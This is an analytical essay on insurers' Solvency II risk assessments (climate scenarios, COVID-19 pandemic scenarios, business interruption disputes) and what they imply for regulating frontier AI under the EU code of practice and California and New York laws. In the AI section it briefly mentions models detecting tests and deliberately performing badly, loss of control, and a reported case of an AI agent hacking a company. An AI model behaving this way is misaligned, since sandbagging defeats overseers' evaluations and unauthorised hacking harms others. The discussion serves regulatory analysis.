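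This argument holds only for harm that is likely to return to the firm. It gives the valley insurer little reason to count the €1 billion, almost none of which will. Insurers as a group have more reason, because they all pay for a warmer climate, but no single insurer can prevent warming by giving up one mine. The case for counting the rest is that somebody should estimate it and the firm often knows most about its own activities. That is a public interest argument, and calling it risk management makes it easy for critics such as Cochrane to say that supervisors are pursuing climate policy by other means.

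EIOPA has tried to combine the two aims through what it calls impact underwriting, in which insurers use their products, prices and advice to encourage customers to reduce climate risks. A discount for farmers who protect their crops from hail reduces both the damage and the insurer's claims. But EIOPA says insurers should still price according to risk, which limits the method. If the mine halved its coal production, its fire risk might hardly change, so the insurer would have no actuarial reason to offer a discount.

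A modest change to the ORSA could account for both risks to the firm and harms it causes. EIOPA already warns insurers not to dismiss physical risk just because reinsurance currently covers it. Limited liability works like free reinsurance, since victims bear the losses above a firm's own funds. An insurer could therefore estimate the total harm its largest activities might cause, and show separately how much of it the firm would bear. The firm with own funds of €1 billion would report €100 billion in total harm and €1 billion in losses to itself. Its capital requirement would not change and its board would still make the decision, but the board and the supervisor would see how far the harm could exceed the firm's own loss.

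Insurers would have an incentive to understate the harm they cause. A written estimate could help a claimant show in court that the firm knew what it was doing, so lawyers would want vague wording. Supervisors would also need someone to give the estimate to, because an insurance supervisor can't close a mine. Solvency II provides such a route for systemic risk by requiring insurance supervisors to share their findings with the authority responsible for financial stability, but it has no equivalent for environmental authorities.

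## COVID-19 as a test of pandemic scenarios

Insurers' pandemic scenarios can be compared with a real pandemic, which is not yet possible for climate scenarios set in 2050. Before COVID-19 spread in early 2020, Solvency II already had a capital charge for pandemics, and many large insurers had run pandemic scenarios for years. Their experience helps answer three separate questions: whether insurers foresaw the hazard, whether they worked out how it would affect their balance sheets, and whether the analysis changed what they did beforehand.

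Pandemic scenarios are easier to write than climate scenarios because insurers could study past outbreaks and most of the losses arrive within a year or two.

### What insurers had before 2020

The standard formula assumes a sudden rise in deaths of 1.5 per 1,000 insured people, according to Insurer Brain's glossary entry *Life catastrophe risk sub-module*. A life insurer that would have to pay €2 billion more than it has set aside if all its customers died would lose €3 million in this shock. Life insurers also need capital for a permanent 15% rise in death rates, according to *Impact of mortality shocks on modelling and insurance valuation*.

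The shock of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 is low by historical standards. Only a century before COVID-19, the autumn wave of the 1918 influenza killed about 4.8 people per 1,000 in Europe, more than three times as many. Better medicine and the better-than-average health of people with life insurance could justify a lower figure. Even so, the EU's rules went further than most. *Vaccinating insurers against pandemics* (Yong, 2021), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that most countries had no specific capital requirement for pandemics, and that the requirements it studied mainly covered deaths.

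Richter and Wilson (2020) give the fullest account of insurers' own scenarios in *Covid-19*. Wilson worked for an insurer in the Allianz group, so this is partly an insider's view. Many companies ran two pandemic scenarios a year, a mild one based on the 2002 SARS outbreak and an extreme one based on 1918. Most rejected the Black Death as too extreme because they wanted a scenario that a firm could survive by acting sensibly.

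Insurers typically concluded that a pandemic would hurt them far more through financial markets than through claims. They reasoned that most victims would be old, very young or in poor countries, where few people have life cover. An earlier study of the German market had estimated that a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic would cause nearly €5 billion in extra life claims, about half of the market's annual gross profit. Insurers expected small losses on property and liability policies because most of these excluded or limited pandemic risk. They also assumed that their staff could work from home.

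It is much less clear how many insurers did this work. Richter and Wilson write that large insurers regularly ran pandemic stress tests, but say they did not know whether small ones did. There seems to be no published figure for pandemic scenarios like EIOPA's 13% for climate scenarios. Insurers also commonly listed pandemics among their emerging risks, but listing a risk requires no analysis. Supervisors were not pressing insurers to do this work either. Intelligent Insurer's *Potential solutions to pandemic risk* reports that Conor Donaldson, formerly of the global supervisors' association IAIS, admitted that a 2018 review of the association's policy direction had not focused on pandemics.

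So insurers did foresee the hazard, at least the large ones. The table compares their typical expectations with what happened.

| | Typical scenario before 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Large losses | Large losses, then a partial recovery |
| Life and health claims | Small | Small |
| Property and liability claims | Small | Tens of billions of dollars by early estimates, with many disputes |
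| Remote working | Manageable | Manageable, though cyberattacks increased |

### Deaths, markets and solvency ratios

The World Health Organization estimated at least 3 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That is about 0.4 per 1,000 people, roughly a quarter of the shock in the standard formula. At this rate, the life insurer in the example would have paid about €0.8 million instead of €3 million. In some European countries the rate was several times the world average, enough to match the shock in the population as a whole. But most of the dead were old, and old people are less likely to have life cover. In the United States, the number of life insurance claims rose by only about 5% in the first half of 2020.

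Financial markets did more damage. Richter and Wilson collected estimates from analysts at three banks, who thought that market movements in the first quarter had cut European insurers' solvency ratios by 16 to 25 percentage points. Falling interest rates, wider bond spreads and lower share prices contributed. Over the year to early May, insurers' shares fell 23.9%, while the wider European market fell 14.9%.

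The effect on solvency over the whole year was smaller. According to EIOPA's *Financial Stability Report* (2021), the median solvency ratio of life insurers fell from 236% at the end of 2019 to 212% in mid-2020, then recovered to 217% by December. The main cause of the fall was lower interest rates, rather than deaths, because they raised the value of obligations lasting decades. The ratio for non-life insurers rose slightly over the year, from 212% to 218%.

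Lockdowns reduced some claims. People drove less, so motor insurance became more profitable, and there were fewer claims for accidents at work. Richter and Wilson don't mention this effect among the typical results of the earlier scenarios. An insurer that considers only how a disaster could cost it money will miss the lines of business that offset the loss.

Insurers' scenarios also seem to have underestimated the economic damage. In a well-known American estimate, a pandemic like that of 1918 would kill 2 million people in the United States and leave output about 4.25% lower than without it. The EU's output fell by 6.2% in 2020, with far fewer deaths relative to its population. SARS had already suggested that a disease could do serious economic damage without killing many people. It killed about 800, but the Asian Development Bank warned that East Asia could lose $28 billion of output,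 or about $35 million per death. The cost came mainly from people's efforts to avoid infection.

### Policies that paid for lockdowns

Insurers had included voluntary and forced restrictions in their pandemic scenarios, and assumed that these would damage the economy, which would reduce the value of their investments. But they mostly had not considered how the same restrictions would affect the policies they had sold to restaurants, hotels and event organisers.

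Business interruption insurance normally pays for lost income only after physical damage such as a fire. Some policies have an extension that also pays if the authorities close the premises because of an infectious disease. Many insurers had sold this extension with a single outbreak in mind, such as a cook's illness that closes a restaurant.

Suppose the valley insurer has sold 2,000 restaurants an extension worth up to €50,000 each. If two of them close in a normal year, it pays at most €100,000. If the government closes every restaurant in the country and the wording covers this, the insurer owes up to €100 million. A loss of that size would halve its own funds and cut its solvency ratio from 160% to 80%. An underwriter who looked at each policy separately would not notice this combined exposure.

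The courts had to decide whether the wording covered a national lockdown. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, brought a test case over 21 sample wordings from eight insurers. Some policies covered closures caused by a disease occurring within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have ordered the lockdown even without the local cases, so those cases had not caused the loss. The Supreme Court disagreed in January 2021, reasoning that the government had responded to all the cases in the country together, so each was a cause of the lockdown and one case within the radius was enough. The insurers lost most of the disputed points.

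German policyholders had less success. Many German policies referred to the diseases listed in the infection protection law, to which the authorities added the new coronavirus at the end of January 2020. Policyholders argued that the reference included later additions, while insurers argued that only the list printed in the contract counted. In January 2022 the highest civil court decided for the insurers on a common version of the wording. An insurer with customers in both countries could therefore have owed money for a lockdown in one and nothing for a similar lockdown in the other. A medical model of the pandemic would not have predicted this, but a lawyer reading the contracts beforehand could have pointed out the risk.

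Scenarios for event cancellation had a similar weakness. Most insurers' worst-case estimates assumed that a few large events might be cancelled in the same year, but the virus stopped nearly all large events at once. The Wimbledon tennis tournament, which had cancellation cover, was called off for the year, while the French Open, which had no such cover, was only postponed. Richter and Wilson suggest that the insurance may explain the difference, which would mean that the cover increased the loss.

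Early estimates of the industry's total losses outside life insurance were very uncertain. One firm of analysts gave a range of $31–86 billion. The broker Willis Towers Watson put a moderate case for Britain and the United States at $38 billion, about half of it for business interruption, and its full range was $11–140 billion. Natural catastrophes had cost insurers $144 billion in 2017, so the industry as a whole could afford the losses, but it was surprising which policies produced them.

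Political pressure was another surprise. Lawmakers in eight American states introduced bills to make insurers pay businesses despite exclusions in their policies. Scenarios in which the exclusions always applied left out the possibility that legislatures might override them.

Richter and Wilson blame the oversight partly on a "silo mentality", in which firms treated pandemics as a matter for their life insurance staff. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, gave a different explanation in 2021, writing that private insurers had generally never been able, or intended, to cover business interruption from a pandemic because of the enormous capital this would take. That explains why most policies excluded the risk, but not why some insurers failed to exclude it clearly. Since then, interest has moved to sharing the cost with governments, and IAIS's *The role of insurance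 supervisors in multi-stakeholder approaches* (2022) reviews proposals for public-private partnerships and risk pools.

### What supervisors and actuaries asked for

Supervisors reacted quickly, mostly by watching insurers' finances. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Survey on how Solvency II measures worked during COVID-19* (2021) gathered answers from 14 member states in November 2020. One supervisor had required every insurer to report a weekly stress test from mid-March to mid-June, combining a 15% fall in share prices with a shift in interest rates of a quarter of a percentage point. Some supervisors had asked for an extra ORSA before the end of 2020, and some had surveyed the pandemic exclusions in insurers' policies. These exclusions were the weak point, but the surveys came after the lockdowns had begun.

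The actuaries thought the standard formula had generally coped. Some respondents considered its mortality shock too high and its pandemic charge for health insurance too low, and some wanted a better way to identify pandemic exposures in non-life business. They did not want the formula recalibrated because of one crisis, and preferred to deal with unusual market movements in the ORSA. This is reasonable for movements that reverse within months. But COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so the view that the mortality shock was too high would be a poor guide to a pandemic that killed people of working age, as the 1918 influenza did.

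EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* appeared in June 2021, more than a year after the first lockdowns. EIOPA told insurers to consider an extra ORSA whenever their risks changed materially, and to run scenarios of varying severity if the pandemic could affect them materially. The scenarios were to allow for lawsuits over cover, state support and possible delayed effects. EIOPA also wanted insurers to check whether their contracts needed clearer exclusions. It expected most insurers to look at least three years ahead, whereas its climate opinion two months earlier had given 80 years as an example of the long term.

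When EIOPA published the statement that July, it expected that most insurers had already included such a scenario. The industry had opposed the statement. Insurance Europe's *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) argued that Solvency II already contained most of the requirements, and that the pandemic was not a new risk in itself but affected risks that insurers already had. That describes what happened well, since the virus affected insurers through share prices, interest rates and policy wording. It is less convincing as an argument against the statement, because insurers were already subject to the existing rules when they overlooked the risk in their policy wording.

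EIOPA also built its 2021 stress test around a prolonged pandemic. The *2021 Insurance Stress Test Report* (2021) covers 44 participants, nearly all of them groups, which together held 75% of the European market. In the scenario, EU share prices fell by 45%, commercial property lost 17.4% of its value, corporate bond yields rose and already low risk-free interest rates fell further. Participants also had to assume more deaths, more illness and a surge in policy cancellations.

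The participants' combined own funds fell by 38.2% and their SCR rose by 7.1%, cutting the solvency ratio from 217.9% to 125.7%. Nine participants dropped below 100%, and seven could recover through measures such as raising capital or selling risky assets. Market shocks again caused most of the damage. The result depended heavily on the rules that soften the effect of market movements on long-term business, and on temporary relief introduced with Solvency II. Without either, the ratio would have fallen from 173.3% to 47.2%.

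EIOPA had assumed that interest rates would stay low for longer. Within three months of the report, Russia invaded Ukraine, and in July 2022 the European Central Bank began raising rates to fight inflation. It was sensible to test for the danger that seemed most pressing in 2021, but the next large shock to insurers came with rising interest rates.

### Capital, state support or preparation?

European insurers came through the pandemic well. This may be because they had enough capital for a bad year of any kind and governments and central banks then rescued the markets, or because they had prepared for a pandemic.

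There is strong evidence that capital held before the pandemic helped insurers withstand it. EIOPA, in its *Financial Stability Report July 2020* (2020), credits a median solvency ratio of 213% at the end of 2019 with helping insurers to withstand the first shocks. Esko Kivisaari, a former chair of the European actuaries' association, told Baker (2021), in *Managing Pandemic Risk*, that existing solvency buffers had been "quite ready to withstand" the crisis. Such capital helps even if nobody predicted a virus. Richter and Wilson, who value scenario analysis, also conclude that capital held beforehand is worth more than plans for action during a crisis. Most of the fall in solvency ratios came from lost own funds, which management cannot quickly replace.

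The effect of state support is harder to separate from that of capital, because the support kept asset prices up while capital was absorbing losses. EIOPA called government and central bank measures "pivotal". Insurers had expected small claims except in trade credit insurance, which pays when a policyholder's business partners fail to settle their bills. But governments lent to struggling companies and delayed many bankruptcies, so trade credit claims stayed low. The European actuaries wrote that public intervention had changed the effects on claims and markets "in previously unimagined ways". A scenario without that intervention would have been too pessimistic about investments, but a firm that relies on similar support next time might be too optimistic.

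Preparation also deserves some credit. Most property policies excluded pandemics or required physical damage, and without those terms claims could have been many times larger. But insurers had set those terms through ordinary underwriting, not necessarily because of an annual scenario. They also moved their staff home without serious disruption, as did banks, law firms and other office-based businesses, many of which had presumably never modelled SARS.

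A fair test would compare insurers that had run pandemic scenarios with similar ones that had not. If the scenarios had mattered, the first group should have had fewer policies with unclear wording and smaller losses relative to their size. Nobody outside the supervisory authorities can make this comparison, because ORSAs are confidential. The published medians are only weak evidence. The typical European non-life insurer is small and may never have run a pandemic scenario, yet the median ratio rose in 2020.

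The evidence therefore favours capital and state support as the main explanation. The clearest evidence suggests that the analysis did not change how insurers prepared. The scenarios identified non-damage business interruption and event cancellation as areas where claims might not be small, yet some insurers still went into 2020 with contracts that their own lawyers could not interpret with confidence.

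### Pandemics in the amended directive

Lawmakers responded by adding pandemics to the ORSA. Article 45(1a) of the amended Solvency II lists the economic and financial developments that every insurer must now consider, starting with interest rates, market indices, inflation and links to other financial firms. Point (e) adds "climate change, pandemics, other mass-scale events and other catastrophes which may affect" insurers.

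Climate change and pandemics are both in this list, but only climate change has its own article on scenarios. The European Parliament and Council prescribe no scenario or severity for a pandemic, and no interval other than that of the ORSA. They require only that the analysis suit the insurer's risks and the scale and complexity of its business. Insurers must write a new ORSA without delay after a significant change in their risks, which is the legal basis for an extra one in the next pandemic. The Commission can extend reporting deadlines in a health emergency.

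Naming pandemics has some value because a supervisor can now object if an ORSA ignores them, and small insurers that never considered them will have to. Naming them may also keep the risk on boards' agendas after the people who remember 2020 have retired. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and Richter and Wilson suspect that this led managers to discount a scenario based on the 1918 pandemic.

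But naming the hazard would not have prevented the main mistake of 2020, because insurers already had pandemics on their risk lists and in their capital requirements. An insurer could comply with point (e) by repeating its old analysis of a market crash, some extra deaths and staff working from home. It could also prepare thoroughly for another COVID-19 by writing better exclusions for infectious disease, and still leave the same kind of gap in its policies for cyberattacks or power cuts.

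The words "other mass-scale events and other catastrophes" cover such cases in principle, but they are hard to enforce because a supervisor can't easily fault an insurer for omitting an event that nobody named. To avoid this problem, Richter and Wilson recommend asking what would cause nearly all the policies in a portfolio to pay their full limit at once. The valley insurer could have asked this about its 2,000 restaurants in 2019. Any answer that involved them all closing on the same day, whether because of a virus, a failure of the card payment system or contaminated water, would have led someone to read the contracts.

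## What the climate mandate implies for assessing frontier AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developer might lose the ability to shut it down. Such an event could lead to claims on many insurance policies at once, as a pandemic can, so it plausibly belongs among the "other mass-scale events" that European insurers must consider in the ORSA. However, Solvency II prescribes specific ORSA scenarios only for climate change, so a supervisor that wanted one for AI would have to request it under the general rules. The European Parliament and Council's reasoning for the climate scenarios would support such a request, because they cited climate change as just one example of a risk that the SCR captures poorly.

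An insurer's AI scenario would mainly measure the claims it might have to pay. The companies that build the models know more about them than insurers do and can do more to prevent harm. The new law that makes AI developers assess the risks of their own models is therefore the closer parallel to the climate mandate.

### What developers must assess

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on the developers of the most capable ones. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply by other means.

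A developer that follows the code identifies its model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. It then tests the model, works out how each harm could occur, and estimates the probability and severity. It decides by its own criteria whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It must finish this process before releasing the model, and it reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

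The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but not the duties on the most advanced models.

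The duties in California's SB 53 have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

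New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, closely follows California's law. But developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers, will be able to add reporting requirements. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

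| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to meet duties already in force | In force | In force from January 2027 |
| Harms covered | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Three kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Scenarios | For every risk identified | Not required | Not required |
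| Regular review | Framework every 12 months, reports on top models every six | Framework every 12 months | Same as California |
| What the authority receives | Full report | Summaries | Summaries |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal law could replace some of these state duties. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

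Developers, like insurers, had begun this work before the law required it. California's legislature noted that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all reported consistently enough. EIOPA made a similar complaint about insurers' climate assessments.

### Naming the risks

The climate mandate names one risk, so a supervisor can object if an insurer leaves it out. This approach transfers well to frontier AI. The EU code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers must write scenarios for each risk as well as list it, which avoids the weakness that COVID-19 exposed in insurers' risk lists.

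An insurer can skip climate scenarios if it explains why its climate risk is immaterial, but a frontier AI developer has no such exemption for these four risks. It must treat all of them as identified, whatever it thinks of its own model. It can still conclude that a risk is low, but only after writing scenarios, testing the model and estimating the harm. It must also define measurable capability levels for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

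This solves the circularity problem in the climate rules, where an insurer judges the risk before analysing it. It creates some unnecessary work, because a developer has to study manipulation even if its model is plainly bad at it. That seems reasonable for a handful of rich companies, but it would be harder to justify for more than 2,000 insurers, many of them small.

Each developer still decides which other risks its model poses, though the code gives examples it should consider, such as major accidents, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. A developer can also claim relief from some duties, such as the six-monthly report, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through the whole process. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, and the developer must foresee no materially different scenario.

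The American state laws make it easier to avoid an assessment. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one and leave much of that judgement to the developer. They also exempt smaller companies from most of the requirements. A developer with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model has to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of its catastrophic risks. The farm mutual raised the same problem under Article 45a. The consequences could be worse for AI, because a small company's model can harm people who have never dealt with the company.

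A developer that reached the frontier with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall entirely outside both laws, however capable its model was. California anticipated this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### A pair of scenarios for AI

Article 45a requires insurers to consider two contrasting scenarios. The EU code requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the developer, so a developer could write five in which its safeguards always hold. Developers can also adapt published examples, such as the sample framework that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote for a hypothetical developer.

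A prescribed pair of scenarios would need an equivalent of temperature, a number that matters to every firm and that no single firm controls. For cyberattacks, this number could be the time between a model's release and when attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Defenders can use the new model during that time to find and fix flaws in their software.

The pair below is an illustration with invented figures. A developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws and would bring in an extra $150 million a month. Defenders need six months to fix the flaws. If attackers get the model before then, they carry out ten successful attacks a month, each costing $40 million, until the flaws are fixed.

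| | Strict rules | No new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Release | After three months of outside testing | At once |
| Attackers have an equally capable model | 12 months after release | 1 month after release, through theft |
| Months in which attacks succeed | 0 | 5 |
| Harm to others | None | $2 billion |
| Cost to the developer | $450 million in lost sales | $100 million in compensation |

As with the two climate scenarios, the two AI futures do different kinds of damage. Strict rules cost the firm money, much as a rapid transition costs the owner of coal bonds. Without strict rules, the harm falls mainly on hospitals, power companies and others that use the software. A developer that copied the ORSA's measure, the loss to the firm, would report that the safer future was more than four times as expensive as the other. An AI version of the mandate would therefore have to specify both rows, or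 at least the row for harm to others.

The estimated harm depends on how long the developer assumes thieves would need. It would fall to $1.2 billion at three months and disappear at six. Supervisors should therefore set this interval themselves, perhaps based on how long comparable models have taken to become freely available, and could let each developer model the rest.

The $2 billion loss might not count as a catastrophic risk in California or New York, in which case a scenario requirement based on their definitions would not cover it. Both laws apply their $1 billion threshold to a single incident, and here each attack costs $40 million. Both laws also cover cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Attacks by human hackers who used the model as a tool would fall outside that category, whereas the EU code includes models that make attacks much easier for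 people.

### Rough estimates

Like EIOPA's climate opinion, the EU code accepts rough estimates. A developer can express its estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and can use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. This is sensible because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

However, two developers can use the same word for very different probabilities. Suppose both report that a $10 billion disaster is "unlikely", but one means a probability of 1% and the other 10%. The expected harm is $100 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. A supervisor could ask each developer what range of probabilities it means, without demanding an exact figure.

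The code also contains three requirements that would improve climate scenarios. A developer must build a safety margin into its judgement, to allow for abilities its tests missed and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Like a reverse stress test, this makes the developer look for the point at which its argument fails. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far, and may give the estimate as a range.

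Supervisors can check that last estimate quickly. If a developer expects to reach the next level of danger in 18 to 24 months and reaches it in six, the AI Office has reason to distrust its other forecasts. Supervisors can't test an insurer's assumptions about 2060 this early, except for the parts that concern the next few years.

### How often and how far ahead

The three-year interval in Article 45a is too long for AI. A developer that released a model every four months would release nine between reviews. The code instead ties a full assessment to each release, and requires an earlier update if something undermines the last assessment, such as a serious incident or access to new tools. Developers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

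California requires developers to submit summaries of internal risks every three months, but a developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the state. In New York, the office must approve the change. New York's rule is better because it lets the office stop a developer from reporting less often just when its internal models are becoming more dangerous.

AI law largely lacks the climate mandate's requirement to look far ahead. Under the EU code, developers check whether their framework will suit the models they expect over the next 12 months, and describe their development plans for the next six months. They also estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger. That estimate has no fixed horizon, but it covers only the date, not what would happen afterward.

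A short horizon is reasonable for most decisions about a fast-changing technology, except, as with insurers, for commitments that outlast the planning period. If a developer makes its model's parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) available for download, it can't take them back. People could still be running the model in 2035, with better tools and without its safeguards. Before an irreversible release, a developer should have to consider what people could do with the model years later, even if it can only assess this qualitatively.

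### Comparing developers

Much of what supervisors learned about climate risk came from comparing firms, as in the Bank of England's exercise. An AI supervisor has some advantages in making such comparisons, because there are few frontier developers and the AI Office receives their reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Each report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant test, and the Office can ask for more.

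The AI Office can also evaluate the models directly and give each the same test. That would provide a common measure that doesn't depend on developers' own assumptions. The measure would be imperfect because a model could detect the test and deliberately perform badly, which the code includes in its definition of deception.

The supervisors' limited resources are a weakness. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If eight developers each released three major models a year, the unit would have to study 24 full reports as well as the updates. An outside group, the Future of Life Institute, has already compared eight developers against the code's measures on identifying risks. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists a published safety framework for only five of them.

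California has less to compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" to enforce the law. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the law's text supports part of its complaint, because developers send the state summaries and not the assessments behind them. But developers must publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least compare their promises, which they can't do with confidential ORSAs.

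New York may get more information than California. Its office can require extra reports, and large developers have to register and pay its running costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration had opened by November 2026 and that the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

### How AI differs from climate change

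Insurers can draw on shared climate science, public pathways and decades of claims data. Outside researchers found the flaws in the retracted *Nature* paper because they could check public work. AI developers, by contrast, mostly test their own models against their own thresholds. Much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker.

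Data on losses are only beginning to accumulate. In July 2026, according to Stan, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the code, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California will publish anonymised, aggregated incident data from 2027 and New York from 2028. Such records should help in assessing frequent, moderate harms, but they will be much less useful for assessing a catastrophe, just as ten years of data on small floods are little help in assessing a very rare one.

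AI developers can also test a finished model in a closed environment and observe how it behaves, whereas climate scientists cannot create the climate of 2050 to see what it does to a house. Capability tests therefore give better evidence about a model's abilities than about how often people will misuse those abilities.

A more basic difference is that insurers are mainly victims of climate change, while developers create AI risk and others would bear most of the harm. AI law reflects this difference. The EU code defines systemic risk by its effects on the public, and New York's law does not count a loss in share value as damage, so a fall in a developer's share price could not by itself make an incident a catastrophe. In an ORSA, by contrast, the loss that matters is a loss of the insurer's own funds.

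An insurer can also express very different harms as a change in its solvency ratio, which gives the board a common scale and a legal minimum. Developers have no such ratio. Instead, the EU code allows a developer to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. In this respect the code is stronger than the climate mandate, which doesn't tell an insurer's board what to do after a bad result. But the code is weakened by letting developers write the criteria. The state laws also give companies a reason to promise little, since they can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks.

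### What the two risks have in common

Climate change and frontier AI could both cause severe harms whose timing and size are hard to estimate. Scientists agree on the direction of climate change but not on its speed or cost, while for AI they disagree about whether some harms, such as loss of control, will happen at all. In both cases a firm can defend almost any estimate, so it is hard for outsiders to prove that a low one is wrong.

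The firms also benefit from low estimates of their own risk, and AI developers benefit much more than insurers. An insurer that judges its climate risk immaterial saves the cost of some analysis, while a developer that judges its model unacceptable can't sell it. In the illustration, a delay of only three months cost $450 million. If insurers sometimes reached convenient conclusions to avoid a few weeks of work, supervisors should expect developers to face stronger pressure to do the same.

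The EU code includes safeguards against this. Under its model arrangement, the executive who monitors systemic risk can't also run research or product development. Companies should also protect staff who report concerns. Like insurers' similar governance rules, these safeguards depend on a board willing to hear bad news.

In both industries, firms hold much of the expertise needed to assess their own risks, but this is more true in AI. Many insurers buy their catastrophe models from other firms, while an AI developer usually builds both the model and many of the tests. The code partly corrects for this. Developers are expected to involve independent evaluators, and one that uses none has to justify the decision to the AI Office. California's law only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and state how far they were involved.

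### Published arguments about the analogy

Several recent works borrow from financial supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) argues that regulators "built buffers, stress tests, and coordinated response pathways" after the 2008 financial crisis rather than banning innovation. It proposes a similar system for frontier AI, with a channel for reporting dangers to those who can defend against them and a method for setting safety buffers. It focuses on risk that builds up inside several developers at once. This is a useful addition to the climate mandate, because two developers can each judge a danger acceptable while both rely on the same faulty safeguard. The paper fairly limits its claim by calling the problem analogous "at least structurally" and asking for an explicit translation of the financial tools.

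*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends the supervision of banks' financial models to AI agents in finance. It notes that "nothing in the discipline is intrinsically financial" and that the discipline applies wherever an institution hands important decisions to a model and must bear the consequences of its errors. The analogy is weaker for AI developers on this last condition, because a bank that uses a bad model loses its own money first, while a developer's model can harm another organization, such as a hospital that uses it.

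*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and concludes that other distortions matter more. If so, the judgment-proof problem is a weaker reason to make developers count harm to others than the example of the firm with €1 billion suggested. The finding is most convincing for large companies and moderate disasters. No company could pay for a pandemic, and for a developer that only just meets California's revenue test of $500 million a year, the smallest damage that counts as catastrophic would equal two years of revenue.

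*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining qualitative and quantitative understanding of frontier AI risk, cites research on whether insurers can cover climate and terrorism risks.

New York has gone further and given the job to a financial regulator. The head of its Department of Financial Services presented the new AI office as building on the department's experience in balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share developers' confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. EIOPA's experience supports this idea, since it needed evidence from many countries to see how much their conclusions differed.

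The main counterargument is about speed. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This counts against writing a pair of AI scenarios into a statute. In the five years and nine months between EIOPA's opinion and the binding duty, a developer that released a model every four months would have released 17. The argument is much weaker against a scenario that a supervisor can revise every year. The New York office can make rules, so it could prescribe such a scenario without waiting for the legislature.
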